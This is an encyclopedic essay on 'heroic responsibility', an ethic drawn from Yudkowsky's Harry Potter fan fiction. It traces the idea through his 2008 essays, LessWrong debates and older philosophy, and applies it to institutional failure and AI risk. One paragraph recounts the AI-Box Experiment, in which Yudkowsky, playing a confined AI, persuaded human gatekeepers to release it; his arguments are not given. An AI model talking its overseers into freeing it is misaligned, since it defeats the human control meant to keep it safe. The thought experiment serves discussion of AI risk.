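# Heroic responsibility: an ethic for individuals facing civilisation-scale risks

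## Where the idea comes from

Heroic responsibility is the stance that a person is accountable for whether an outcome happens, regardless of their role, what the rules permit or how badly other people perform. Neither reporting a problem to the right office nor doing one's best ends that responsibility. The American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the phrase in a quarrel between two schoolchildren in his Harry Potter fan fiction. Readers have since applied it to real problems, including the risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence.

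Yudkowsky was one of the first people to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI systems to pursue what people want. According to his author biography on Goodreads, *Time* magazine named him one of the hundred most influential people in AI in 2023. He also founded LessWrong, a website for essays and argument about how to reason better. The movement around the site, the rationalist community, worries a great deal about AI. It shares many members with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. People in both movements often ask what one person should do about enormous problems, so they were a receptive audience for the phrase "heroic responsibility".

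Civilisation-scale risks are threats that could kill most people or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Writers in the field call the worst of them existential risks. Arguments about how to respond to these risks often centre on consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong according to their results. The usual rival view is that there are moral constraints, which are rules against acts such as lying or killing that hold even when breaking them seems to give better results. Rationalists often call such rules deontology. Heroic responsibility sounds consequentialist, since the job is finished only when the result is achieved, but the phrase alone doesn't specify what someone may do to achieve it.

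The fan fiction is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, or HPMOR. Yudkowsky began it on Fanfiction.net in 2010, according to the Répertoire des écritures numériques, a catalogue of digital writing. He finished it with chapter 122 on 14 March 2015, according to LessWrong's discussion thread for that chapter. In this version Harry's aunt Petunia has married a biochemist, and Harry arrives at the wizarding school Hogwarts knowing a lot about science and science fiction. He is already thinking about blame in chapter 2, where the line at the top begins "Of course it was my fault" and gives the reason that nobody else present could be responsible for anything.

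### The quarrel in chapter 75

The phrase appears at the end of a long storyline about school bullies. Hermione Granger, Harry's friend and academic rival, is sick of schoolmates treating her as a minor character in Harry's story. She and seven other girls form the Society for the Promotion of Heroic Equality for Witches. Someone keeps leaving notes under her pillow with the location of the next fight, and the girls go there and intervene. Much later, the Potions teacher, Severus Snape, admits that he left the notes.

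The older students hit back. HPMOR Podcast (2012), a volunteer audio production, collected the minor characters' lines for its actors, and these lines show how nasty the fights get. Jaime Astorga, a seventh-year, announces that he is a bully, that he is about to beat up his victim and that "we'll see if anyone stops me". Soon afterwards Hannah Abbott, one of the girls, is on the floor screaming from a hex that has cramped her legs. Harry eventually intervenes, in a way that another boy calls "ridiculous and frankly insane", and Hermione comes away frightened and furious with him.

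When the two argue in chapter 75, Hermione says that she would have done "the responsible thing" by telling Professor McGonagall, the deputy headmistress, and letting her take care of it. Harry replies that this is what someone playing the role of a responsible girl would do. He tentatively names an alternative ("You could call it heroic responsibility, maybe") in a speech that editors have copied onto LessWrong's *Heroic Responsibility* page.

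Harry tells Hermione that whatever happens, "it's always your fault". If she reports the bullies to McGonagall and McGonagall fails to stop them, Hermione is still responsible for what follows. He doesn't accept the school rules, someone else being in charge, or even having tried her best as excuses. If she thinks her job ends with the report, he says, she is treating Hannah's beating as all right because it is no longer her fault. Her job ends when she has done "whatever it takes" to protect the other girls permanently.

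Harry rejects the idea that a person stops being responsible for a problem once they have told McGonagall about it. He never says that telling her is a mistake, and it might be the best thing to do first. One reader who defended the speech on LessWrong based the whole defence on the point that reporting a problem is only the first step.

Readers disagree about whether Harry judges McGonagall fairly. One critic pointed out that Harry knows she is intelligent and well-meaning, so he could have told her everything that made him worry about the bullies. Another reader replied that horrible events routinely surprise the adults at Hogwarts, who seem unwilling to take responsibility for anything they did not already expect. If the second reader is right, Harry's advice suits Hogwarts, and how well it applies elsewhere depends on how much other institutions resemble the school.

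The chapter also contains a Latin verse by Godric Gryffindor, one of the school's founders. In rough translation, the rescuer has no rescuer, and the defender has no lord, no father or mother, and nothing above. The verse is bleaker than Harry's speech because it leaves the rescuer with nobody above to take the job, while Harry only forbids Hermione to pass the job upward and forget about it.

### Fault analysis

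By chapter 90 of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a troll has killed Hermione. Harry is guarding the room where her body lies when McGonagall comes to talk to him, and he tells her that she has misunderstood how responsibility works. A reader in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 20* quoted his explanation at length.

Harry borrows the idea of fault analysis from engineering. After a failure, the analyst looks for a part of the system that somebody can change, because only a change will prevent the next failure. Gravity contributes to every fall from a cliff, but blaming it is useless, since "gravity isn't going to change next time". Harry treats other people like gravity when they are not going to change their actions. He concludes that blame helps only when he directs it at himself, because his own actions are the only ones he can change by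 assigning blame.

This is a better argument than the one in chapter 75, where "always your fault" sounds like a moral judgement. Here, a person who calls something their fault is deciding where to look for ways to change the outcome, and they can do that without believing they behaved worse than anyone else.

It is still flawed, because some people, unlike gravity, change when somebody tells them they got it wrong. McGonagall herself is an example. In Gretta's 2025 interview *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore*, Yudkowsky describes her as someone who at first mainly tries to keep the children under control, then comes to see this as a flaw in herself and changes. Harry also breaks his own rule. In HPMOR's *Chapter 91*, he discovers that the staff have brought his parents into a school where a killer may be at large, and he demands of McGonagall, "What exactly were you thinking?"

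Harry applies the method in the same chapter when he goes back over the lunch during which Hermione died. He could have shouted across the Great Hall for anyone with a Time-Turner, a device for short trips into the past. He could also have committed himself to finding someone after lunch who would send Professor Flitwick a message two hours into the past, and Flitwick could have reached Hermione long before the troll did. Harry then looks for weaknesses in the plan and considers that he might have heard of her death before he could send anything. His tentative guideline for next time is never to risk learning that he is too late before he has gone back.

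This is sound engineering, since it produces a rule that Harry can use. But Yudkowsky does not present it as healthy. Snape, who feels guilty about the death of Harry's mother, wonders aloud whether McGonagall has sent him in as a warning of where taking the blame leads. Later Harry's father orders him not to hurt anyone, and Harry answers that a code like Batman's wrongs innocent people unless whoever keeps it can "actually protect everyone". He adds that he has just proved he can't. Harry still feels as strongly as before that he must protect people, but his failure has begun to weaken his attachment to the rules about how to do it.

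HPMOR presents a fairly lenient view of people who fail to act. In *Chapter 93*, Harry looks at the students in the Great Hall and feels revulsion. One of the voices in his head, which he names after the school's Houses, tells him that blaming them is unreasonable. They have not had his opportunities to learn, people can freeze in emergencies without being selfish, and he was slow to start moving himself.

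Readers in the chapter 90 thread disagreed about whether anyone should think this way. The person who quoted the speech loved it and often gave themselves the same advice, but struggled to find "a non-awful way" of giving it to others, who might hear it as an instruction to self-flagellate. Another reader thought Harry was plain wrong if he meant it, and advised, "Don't blame yourself, choose better." This reader argued that people blame one another to work out whom to approach and whom to avoid. Since nobody can avoid themselves, the reader considered self-blame a category error that was likely to lead to depression.

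The most telling contribution came from someone who had been through a similar emergency, in which a cousin died. They wrote that while there was still something to do, there was no room for guilt, only action and frantic thinking. Guilt came afterwards. They recommended "taking responsibility but not blame". This is one person's recollection, but it identifies the problem well. The two readings of "your fault" prompt the same behaviour during the emergency and differ in effect only afterwards.

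### The essays of October 2008

Harry shares his contempt for "trying your best" with Yudkowsky, who argued for it in his own name in a series of posts in October 2008, about two years before the novel.

Yudkowsky's *Trying to Try* (2008) starts from a line in *Star Wars* where the Jedi master Yoda tells his pupil that there is no try. Yudkowsky used to think the line was stupid, because nobody can simply decide to succeed and no plan is certain to work. He came to agree with it by distinguishing between two goals. Someone who sets out to flip a switch makes the plan most likely to flip it. Someone who sets out to *try* to flip the switch aims instead to have a plan that might flip it. The second goal is far easier to achieve, because nearly any effort will convince a person that they have tried.

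Yudkowsky gives the example of a person who wants to try to make a million dollars. They can buy a lottery ticket, and if they had only one dollar left after lunch, they have even tried their best, because they used all their available resources. But they haven't asked what the goal requires, which might be three times their life savings. In theory, maximising the chance of success is all anyone can do, but Yudkowsky is making a claim about psychology. He argues that people who aim at "maximising my chances" settle for the first plan that comes to mind, and that only those who want the result itself do the work that maximises their chances.

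Commenters quickly found limits to Yudkowsky's argument. One had tried to become a historian and failed, then tried to become a mathematician and succeeded. He wrote that he could have given up sleep for history, but that this would have been dumb, because superficial trying is the right policy for things that are hard and not that important. Another, an engineer, tries things to find out how they break. Both are right, but neither point applies to the case Yudkowsky cares about, where the goal matters above all else and a failed first attempt may leave no chance for a second.

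Yudkowsky's *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008), published a week later, extends the demand to problems that nobody can see how to solve. It ranks kinds of effort. The lowest is the wish to keep getting stronger. Next is the desperate effort, made as if one's life were at stake, and then the extraordinary effort, which means leaving one's training and comfort behind. A person can do all of this and still have only a clear conscience to show for it. The highest kind is to intend to solve the problem and accept no substitute. Yudkowsky justifies it by observing that "impossible" rarely refers to a proof. It usually means "I see no way to do this", and a few years' study can change that.

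Yudkowsky's illustration is a game he called the AI-Box Experiment, in which he played an AI locked in a computer. The other player, the gatekeeper, only had to keep refusing to let it out to collect $10. Yudkowsky won, and then won again for $20 against a better-known opponent. He never disclosed his arguments and said only that he had done it "the hard way".

Although the essay's title suggests confidence, Yudkowsky argues against convincing yourself that you are likely to succeed, because people who feel sure of winning may put in less effort. He wants people to keep the reasons for failure in mind, because anyone who forgets them will seize on a false solution. He applied this attitude mainly to his own work on building a "Friendly AI", his name at the time for a superhuman AI that is safe for humanity. He considered this impossible in the essay's sense, so he distrusted any proposal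 that needed only ordinary effort. He was therefore applying the attitude to a civilisation-scale risk before it was called heroic responsibility.

He was also frank about how hard this was on him. People later offered him thousands of dollars in stakes for more rounds of the AI-Box game. He played three, won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose. The losing and the desperation "wrecked" him for two days.

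The essays supply half of what Harry tells Hermione. They are about effort, specifically that of a person alone with a problem who is tempted to settle for having tried. The novel adds the other half, which is about roles, rules and handing a problem to someone in authority, such as the deputy headmistress.

### From the novel to LessWrong

In August 2012 Yudkowsky posted a link on LessWrong to a Reddit discussion of the speech, recommending the replies rather than the opening post. HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes* also record this, and quote a Reddit user, PlacidPlatypus, who thinks it does not much matter whose fault something is. In this view, responsibility "refers to what you are willing to do about it", not to a fact about the past or the future. If I say that something is not my responsibility, I am therefore admitting that I am unwilling to do anything to make it turn out right.

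LessWrong's readers were less united. One called Harry's view "ethical solipsism", as if he alone had duties and everyone else's actions were consequences of his. Another turned the charge against Harry's critics, asking why a harm should matter only when it is one's own fault. A more careful commenter separated two uses of moral language. We use it to judge other people, partly in order to negotiate with them, and roles and rules make sense there. We also use it to choose our own actions, and for that we need to know only what will achieve what we value. The commenter thought Harry confuses the two, because he sensibly chooses his actions by their results but then holds himself to an impossible standard by judging himself bad after any failure.

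LessWrong also has a reference page for the phrase. The first version, preserved in the page's edit history, defined heroic responsibility as "the responsibility to get the job done no matter what". A later editor added a clause about not shifting any responsibility for completing the job on to others. This brought the definition closer to the scene, where the quarrel is entirely about delegation.

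Editors have since attached about forty posts to the page, dated from January 2008 to April 2026. They include both October essays, chapters 75 and 90 of the novel, a 2014 post by Nate Soares called "On saving the world", and a 2014 debate that began with a nurse's doubts. Some of the posts are critical, such as "Against responsibility" (2017) and "Heroic responsibility is morally neutral" (2025). LessWrong's users evidently treat the phrase as a live proposal about how to act, and not just as a quotation from a favourite book.

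Yudkowsky encouraged readers to connect the story to real life. In his author's notes of November 2012, he asked anyone who wanted to live in a saner world to donate to the Center for Applied Rationality, a new organisation that taught reasoning skills. The podcast's notes on chapter 75 reproduce this appeal.

### How far Yudkowsky agrees with Harry

The novel opens with a warning that, outside the science, its characters' views may not be the author's, and that not everything its hero does is a lesson in wisdom. Yudkowsky explains in *Author's Notes, Ch. 81* that he wrote the whole bullying storyline so that the last line of chapter 78, in which Hermione is under arrest for attempted murder, would make sense. The speech on heroic responsibility was written as part of that storyline, so it need not be a statement of his own views.

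The 2025 interview contains his fullest account of how he sees his hero. He told Gretta that Harry is his own eighteen-year-old self with "all the brakes taken off" and the wisdom and constitution scores swapped, as on a role-playing game's character sheet. He counts the missing brakes as a flaw, but he thinks the best flaws to give a character are mistakes the author once made and can still sympathise with. He sees his younger self as someone who charged ahead and got things wrong, and who also "got some things right that others got wrong". Harry's trouble at the start, he adds, is that not enough bad things have happened to him.

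Yudkowsky gives Hermione more credit in the interview than Harry does in his speech. He prefers conflicts between good and good to conflicts between good and evil, and he wrote Hermione as both a hero and a sensible young lady. In his view, she was partly playing the role of a hero when she founded the society, and her real heroism came when she ran into an actual case of bullying and stopped it without much thought. If his preference for conflicts between good and good also shaped chapter 75, her answer about McGonagall deserves more respect than Harry gives it.

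Readers have drawn opposite lessons. HPMOR Podcast's *(68) Production Notes* looks back over the arc and doubts that its message was "everyone must be a hero, or they are a failure", since Hermione ends it as a supporting character and a much better version of herself. A reader in the chapter 90 thread complained that the idea is too loosely defined to separate attending to what you can affect from feeling like a horrible person, and found it hard to tell whether Yudkowsky overlooked the second reading or endorsed it. Another pointed out that Harry is a poor test case, because he has a superhuman dark side and failure just hardens him, whereas a real person who held themselves to his standard would probably break after failing.

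A reader who wrote the podcast's notes on chapter 75 had learned the same code from his parents and held to it while watching the nightly news. He says that this, along with other causes including a disposition to mental instability, nearly broke him. He still thought the code was ideal, but one that "only gods can uphold".

Yudkowsky seems to accept Harry's standard but distrust the way Harry carries it out. Under his own name, he had defended refusing to accept "I tried my best", and he praised Reddit replies that treat responsibility as willingness to act. The evidence of distrust is the lack of limits on Harry's behaviour, the damage in chapter 91 and a magical vow that restrains him late in the book. Harry and Yudkowsky differ most plainly on when the rule applies. Harry tells a twelve-year-old that it applies "no matter what", whereas Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that shutting up and doing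 the impossible "should be reserved for very special occasions", and that nobody should make an effort more heroic than it has to be.

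## How it differs from ordinary duty

An ordinary duty comes from a role or a rule, and a person fulfils it by doing the required act. Suppose an engineer at a lift manufacturer discovers that the emergency brake on one model can seize in cold weather. Her contract requires her to report safety flaws to the head of safety. She sends an accurate report the same afternoon, and the head of safety thanks her. Six months later the company is still selling the lift with the same brake.

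Ordinary duty required her to send a prompt, accurate report to the right person, and an auditor could confirm that she did without looking at a lift. Heroic responsibility makes her answerable for whether the brakes work, so she has not fulfilled it while they remain faulty.

The engineer's ordinary duty ended when she sent the report, but her heroic responsibility lasts until nobody can ride in a lift with that brake, and she can't tell in advance how much work that will take. She might ask what became of the report, learn that the purchasing department rejected the new part over its price, take the matter to the board and then go to the regulator. One LessWrong commenter also allows a person to give up after weighing the downsides of continuing against the chance of success. The engineer might do that if the company was about to scrap the model anyway, but not merely because she had sent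 the report. This exception conflicts with Harry's "no matter what", but a usable version of the ethic needs it, because otherwise a single lost cause would occupy someone for life.

She could say that she had no authority to halt production, that someone else controlled the budget, and that she did her best. These are good excuses by ordinary standards, since most people accept that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Harry would accept none of them. Her lack of authority may fully excuse her, but it doesn't make the brake any less likely to seize in January.

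Ordinary duty also lets her hand the problem over. Once the head of safety has the report, the head of safety is responsible for dealing with the flaw. Under heroic responsibility, she can hand over the work but still answers for the result. Some ordinary jobs come close to this. Hyman Rickover, the admiral known as the father of the American nuclear navy, wrote of responsibility that "you may delegate it, but it is still with you". But Rickover was describing responsibility that is "rightfully yours", and Harry does not require that.

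Professional codes narrow the gap further. The American National Society of Professional Engineers requires its members to notify their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if someone overrules their judgement and this endangers life or property. An engineer who follows that code will do much of what Harry would want. The difference appears if the regulator ignores her too, because she has then done her duty under the code even though the lifts are no safer.

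### The car dealer and the intern

On 4 November 2025, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth published an explainer on heroic responsibility on LessWrong. He was surprised that the site had no introduction to it for people who didn't already know the culture around it. His example is a man who owns a car dealership.

The dealership sells a car with a faulty part. The customer calls sales, which passes the complaint to legal, which passes it to the garage. The garage can't find a replacement and sends the complaint back to legal, which sends it on to finance, and it keeps circulating. Handling such a case is nobody's job, so it falls to the owner, because he loses money if nobody acts. Wentworth then makes the problem harder. The owner hires Bob to run the advertising, but some days Bob doesn't send out any ads. This time the job is assigned to someone who isn't doing it, so the owner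 must get Bob to do it or find someone who will. Finally, the owner replaces Bob with an outside agency, whose departments pass the problem of the missing ads around among themselves. The owner now has to get the problem fixed through another company's bureaucracy, where he can't give anyone orders.

Answering for an outcome means that the owner's responsibility stays the same even as his control shrinks at each step. He can delegate the work as long as he makes sure it will happen.

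Several commenters thought Wentworth had picked the wrong person as an example, because everyone expects an owner to look after the business and the ordinary word for that is "responsibility". One proposed someone in the legal department, perhaps an intern, who notices the complaint being passed around. Although it is explicitly not the intern's job, the intern tells each department head that they need to decide who will deal with it. If the heads are too proud to take advice from an intern, the intern can let them think the idea was theirs, or threaten to take it to the chief executive. As a real example, the same commenter gave E. D. Morel, who exposed abuses in the Congo when nobody expected him to. Another commenter cited Oskar Schindler.

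Wentworth replied that whether people outside leadership should behave like this is a separate question from what the concept means. That is fair, but the commenters have the stronger argument about the concept. In chapter 75 Hermione is a pupil with no authority over the bullies, and Harry's complaint is that she treats her lack of authority as the end of the matter. The intern example shows that a person can pursue a result the way the dealer does, even without owning anything.

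Another commenter thought "heroic" was needed only because "responsibility" had lost its older meaning. In this view, "responsibility" once meant answering for results and now means following rules, much as "literally" has come to mean "figuratively". Adding "heroic" restores the older meaning for now, but the commenter imagined a company adopting "heroic responsibility" as a corporate value and the staff ignoring it because they took it as a demand for more work for less pay.

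Many of the idea's defenders think that nobody can assign heroic responsibility to anyone else. One described it as "a thing you decide on". The novel offers some support for this view. Hermione had already chosen to be a heroine when she founded her society, so when Harry tells her what "being a heroine" involves, he is explaining a role she chose for herself.

But Harry also says "whatever happens, no matter what", which can do harm. One commenter had a friend who made credible threats of suicide and insisted that it would be his fault if her life was ruined. He found the idea of heroic responsibility "immensely toxic" in that friendship, and escaped only by deciding that he was not ultimately responsible. Someone asked whether it was still heroic responsibility if another person was pushing it onto you. Another reader answered that, by Harry's logic, the friend's pressure would be just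 one more excuse. A rule that you must choose the responsibility yourself is clearly better for that friendship, but it amends Harry's speech more than it interprets it.

Employers and the public can push the role onto people too. In *Supererogatory Duties and Caregiver Heroic Testimony*, Weigel uses the philosopher Beth DeVolder's term "compulsory heroism" for casting people as heroes for doing their moral duty, which distracts from the conditions that make the duty so hard on them. Weigel's example is nursing in the early months of COVID-19. Some hospitals required nurses to work while sick with the virus, and many nurses could not get tests while athletes and actors were tested daily. Many nurses objected to the word "hero", which Weigel reads as a protest against the compulsion rather than modesty. The lift company could do something similar if it praised its engineer for pursuing the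 brake problem for six months but left its reporting system unchanged.

### Wei Dai's puzzle

Wentworth's closing definition is that if nobody else is actually going to solve a problem, it is my job to make sure it gets solved. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime LessWrong contributor who has also criticised the idea's effects on the race to build superhuman AI, pointed out that this definition is absurd because it makes each of the world's countless problems that nobody is going to solve my job.

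Dai also could not see what "heroic" added if the idea was that people should pick the problem where an hour of their time does the most good, or the one they are unusually well placed to solve. Effective altruists already give that advice.

One commenter answered that heroic responsibility covers every part of a problem, but only for problems a person has taken on. A dealer who takes it for the dealership must chase the ad agency but is not responsible for curing malaria. This limit works well for a dealership, which has a limited scope, but less well for a civilisation-scale risk. Preventing an AI catastrophe involves research, law, diplomacy, the behaviour of several companies and the mood of voters, so a person who takes it on is again responsible for nearly everything.

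The reply that I decide what to take on removes the absurdity completely. Problems I leave alone may go unsolved, but I haven't failed in a responsibility by leaving them. But "I never took that one on" then becomes a convenient excuse, which the engineer could use about the brake. A defender can answer that the engineer would at least have to tell herself this, knowing that she was leaving the brake as it was, whereas someone who thinks the report settled matters never faces the choice.

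A third commenter suggested that if a job seems absurd for someone to take on, it probably isn't theirs. The commenter added "only probably" because of the bystander effect, the tendency of people in a group to leave an emergency to one another. This qualification greatly weakens the suggestion. If people in a crowd can feel that an injured stranger is none of their business, that feeling is poor evidence of who is responsible.

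In Secular Solstice's *Does Somebody Have To*, a speech written for the rationalist community's midwinter gathering, the speaker admires people who think "I'm going to do something about that", but worries that some listeners tell themselves "somebody has to and no one else will" about a badly organised book review or a mediocre school board secretary. So the speaker first asks whether somebody has to. This is a sensible question that rules out the book review, but it doesn't rule out any serious problem.

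None of the replies gives a way to choose among serious problems, and I doubt that heroic responsibility contains one. It is about how to treat a problem after taking it on, while the advice Dai mentions is about which problem to take on. That advice is also incomplete, because somebody can pick the best cause, do a reasonable year's work on it and never check whether the work changed anything. The two complement each other, and Dai's puzzle arises from expecting heroic responsibility to cover both.

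### Does it mean that nobody else can be trusted?

A critic in LessWrong's 2014 debate thought that the idea assumes everyone except the hero is unable to do their job. *Moral Heroism, Pt 2*, a 2015 Applied Sentience post by Aaron Gertler, credits Yudkowsky with saying almost the same thing, that heroic responsibility is implicitly a conviction that "no one else can be trusted to do the [right] thing". Gertler gives the source only as "somewhere in this Tumblr thread". The quotation is not good evidence of what Yudkowsky believes, because the original can't be traced and the square brackets show that someone altered at least one word.

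Gertler's own explanation is milder than the quotation. If the people around you seem to be in trouble, he writes, "you can't assume anyone else will help them". Someone can follow that advice without assuming that no help is coming. His examples also depend on trusting others. In one, a city-dweller hears screaming outside, looks out of the window and calls 911, which means relying on the police.

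Heroic responsibility rules out using trust as a reason to stop checking. One LessWrong reader suggested that Harry tell McGonagall about the bullies, watch what happens, and escalate if the bullying continues. Someone could follow that plan and still think highly of McGonagall. If the lift company's head of safety fixes 19 of every 20 flaws reported to the office, the engineer is right to trust the office and also right to telephone in a month, because a call takes five minutes and an unfixed flaw could kill someone. If the flaw were only a flickering light, the same record would be a good reason not to call.

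The commenter who proposed the intern also warned against the suspicious version. In that commenter's view, it is a mistake to act as if only you can take heroic responsibility, because some people around you may have taken it already and others are part of the solution just by doing their jobs. Someone who cares about the outcome needs an accurate picture of these people, and contempt makes it harder to form one.

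### Older ideas it resembles

Philosophers had written about most of the ideas behind heroic responsibility before Yudkowsky. In "Saints and Heroes" (1958), J. O. Urmson argued that a moral theory is inadequate if it sorts acts only into duties, permissible acts and wrongs, because none of these categories fits a doctor's decision to volunteer in a plague-stricken city. Philosophers now call such acts supererogatory, meaning that they do good beyond what duty requires.

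Heroic responsibility and Urmson's heroism both involve a willingness to do what nobody could demand, but only heroic responsibility is concerned with success. Urmson's doctor is a hero even if he catches the plague on his second day and saves nobody, whereas Harry would say the job isn't finished. The two also describe the hero's obligation differently. On the usual account, an act cannot be both supererogatory and a duty, yet a person who takes heroic responsibility feels bound to act. Urmson noticed that real heroes often say they only did their duty. He thought they were sincere but mistaken, because nobody else could have blamed them for staying at home.

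Weigel defends an account by the philosopher Dale Dorsey that better accommodates the hero's point of view. Dorsey separates what morality requires from what a person must do all things considered, which also depends on their own welfare, the law and their other roles. In his example, Rose has enough money that morality requires her to help others, but helping would be a burden, and all things considered she may live the life she wants. If she helps, she does her moral duty and still goes beyond what she must do all things considered. The engineer could think of the brake in the same way, since morality might require her to keep pushing while the risk to her career makes it permissible to stop. Another philosopher, Alfred Archer, objects that Dorsey's account does not explain why it would be inappropriate to demand that a soldier throw himself on a grenade. Calling the sacrifice a moral duty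 does seem to invite that demand.

Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) is closer to Harry's view of excuses. Singer argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. A passer-by should wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even though it will muddy their clothes, and whether or not other people are standing by doing nothing. Singer also considers someone who reasons that they need only give £5 to a famine fund because the fund would have enough if everybody gave that much. The reasoning fails because not everybody will give £5. Harry makes the same point about McGonagall when he says that people should plan around what others will do rather than what they ought to do.

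Singer's principle does not require people to achieve the result. A donor who has given until giving more would mean sacrificing something comparable has done everything Singer asks, even if the famine goes on. Singer also limits the sacrifice, whereas Harry never mentions a limit. But Singer's principle applies to every comfortable person, whether or not they have chosen it, so it is much harder to turn down than a burden people choose for themselves.

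The English philosopher Bernard Williams described something like heroic responsibility in order to attack it. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), he argued that consequentialism commits people to *negative responsibility*, which makes them as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. In his best-known example, a traveller called Jim meets a captain who is about to have 20 villagers shot. The captain offers to let 19 go if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, a consequentialist will hold him responsible for 20 deaths, though the captain gave the order. Williams thought that Jim might well be right to accept, but that this reasoning ignores the special responsibility each of us has for what *we* do. He also objected that it lets other people's projects determine how a person must live, because any of those projects can create a new obligation to drop everything.

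Harry's "it's always your fault" shares with negative responsibility the feature Williams disliked: other people's wrongdoing never reduces your own responsibility. But Harry's version also demands persistence. Jim makes one choice and his case is over, whereas Harry wants Hermione to keep going until the girls are safe for good. When the responsibility is chosen, it also avoids part of Williams's objection. If I take on only the outcomes I care about, they are my projects, and pursuing them doesn't alienate me from my own life. This answer doesn't work when somebody else chooses the outcomes for me, as in the case of the suicidal friend.

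The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas came closest to the modern idea of heroic responsibility. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) he argued that technology had given human beings the power to end human life on earth, and that this power brings a duty to ensure that human life continues. He distinguished answering for past deeds from being responsible for something that depends on you. His model for the second was a parent's care for a newborn child, a duty nobody can fulfil just by following a procedure. Like heroic responsibility, his account is about the future and civilisation-scale risks. But he addressed his imperative to public policy more than to private conduct, and he advised giving more weight to bad forecasts than good ones when in doubt. His account doesn't call for individuals to take charge alone, and he might well have been alarmed by anyone who did.

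### Credit, blame and control

Problems are often easier to fix when you caused them. drmaciver's *Distributing blame* explains why with examples from software. If you keep writing buggy code, you can learn to write it better or decide that the improvement isn't worth the effort. If a coworker keeps writing it, you can persuade them to change, clean up after them, get them fired, leave, or ignore the problem. Most of these options are hard or frightening, and cleaning up is the worst because it drains you and makes you look unproductive.

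This is awkward for Harry's fault analysis, in which he blames himself because his own actions are the ones he can change. When I am at fault, I usually know about the problem and have the power to change it. Saying that a coworker's bug is my fault gives me neither the knowledge nor the power. The engineer didn't design the purchasing process that rejected the new brake, and calling the rejection her fault won't get her into the meeting. She still has to find out what she can influence, and she can't do that by blaming herself.

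An example helps separate three things that are easily confused. Suppose a company will replace a brake only if the chief executive, A, signs the order and at least one of two engineers, B and C, supplies test results. All three act, and the company replaces the brake.

*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person. Without A, there would have been no signature and no new brake, so A's impact is 1, the whole result. Without B, the company would still have had C's results, so B's impact is 0, and C's is 0 for the same reason. But the project would have failed if B and C had both been absent.

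The *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides the credit by averaging over the six orders in which the three could join one at a time. In each order, all the credit goes to the person who completes the project by joining. When A joins first, the second person to join completes it, so B gets the credit in one order and C in the other. In the remaining four orders, an engineer has already joined before A, so A completes it. The average gives A 4/6 of the credit and B and C 1/6 each.

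| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Counterfactual impact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share if each claims the whole | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The Shapley values always add up to the whole result, but the counterfactual impacts do so here only by coincidence. If the project had needed all three people, each would have had a counterfactual impact of 1, for a total of 3. The total can exceed the result because counterfactual impact doesn't measure a person's share of it.

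Under heroic responsibility, each of the three acts as if the whole project were theirs. This works well as a policy. If B and C each stay at home because they expect the other to supply results, the brake stays as it is. Even if C delivers nine times in ten and A is certain to sign, B's results make the difference one time in ten, which is easily worth a day's testing when the brake might kill someone.

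The policy also changes what B pays attention to. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that A will sign. The company then replaces the brake 45% of the time if C runs the tests alone, and 50% of the time if B runs her own tests too. If B instead leaves the tests to C and spends the day making certain that A signs, the figure rises to 90%. An engineer who thinks her job is to supply test results will probably do that, but one who sees her job as getting the brake replaced has a reason to go and see the chief executive.

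The same attitude is false as a belief about credit. One LessWrong commenter called it a "dark art" because anyone who holds it must knowingly depart from the Shapley values. Three people cannot each have produced the whole of one result, and a funder who believed all three would pay for the brake three times. The error does as much damage when the project fails. If B and C deliver their results and A still refuses to sign after B pleads with A, B may usefully ask what else would have persuaded A, but she would be wrong to conclude that she was solely responsible for the refusal.

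## The case for adopting it

Defenders of heroic responsibility have made their case in pieces, across a novel, a book about institutions and many forum posts. Put together, it has five steps:

1. Some grave risks are nobody's job.
2. Institutions often leave such problems unsolved, even when they employ capable people, because nobody inside them gains by solving them.
3. People who do want to help stop looking for solutions too early, because they have an excuse that satisfies them.
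4. Doing nothing causes enormous harm but attracts little blame, so the fear of blame won't get anyone to act.
5. The problem will therefore remain unless somebody treats the outcome as their own.

A speaker at a 2025 retreat for organisers of university effective altruism groups put the first step of the argument bluntly: "Nobody thinks it's their job to course correct society at large." Nobody gets paid for it either. Wentworth's car dealership had an owner who stood to lose money, but a civilisation-scale risk has no such owner.

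### Why institutions leave problems alone

The second step draws on Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*. Its opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), retells an old joke in which an economist sees a $20 bill on the street and decides it can't be real, because somebody would already have picked it up. He should pick it up if the street is quiet, but a bill that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station is probably fake.

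Yudkowsky tells the two situations apart by looking at incentives. Anyone who spots a mispriced share can get rich by trading on the mistake, and the trades correct the price, so obvious mistakes don't last. But nobody can get rich by correcting a central bank. Yudkowsky believed that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars. This didn't surprise him, because its governors earn no bonus when the economy grows.

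He makes the same point about research with a toy model, in which a project needs both a researcher, who wants citations, and a grantmaker, who wants prestige. If a project would save many lives but bring neither citations nor prestige, nobody does it, even though nobody involved is stupid or malicious. An altruistic researcher can't find a funder, and an altruistic funder can't find a qualified researcher.

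The theory is more convincing than its main example. Yudkowsky wrote that Japan's output had been falling until the Bank of Japan changed course in 2013, and that real growth then immediately reached 2.3%. Matthew Barnett (2023) checked the official figures in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*. He found that output had not been falling, except during the Great Recession, and could see no significant change in the trend after 2013. Scott Sumner, the economist whose blog had persuaded Yudkowsky, replied that the new policy probably did help but that "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive. So Yudkowsky may well have been right to favour the new policy while badly overstating the stakes.

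Picking the right expert in an existing dispute, as he had done, is also fairly easy. In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, he says it takes far less work than making an original contribution to a healthy field. He compares it to guessing which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race, rather than winning the race.

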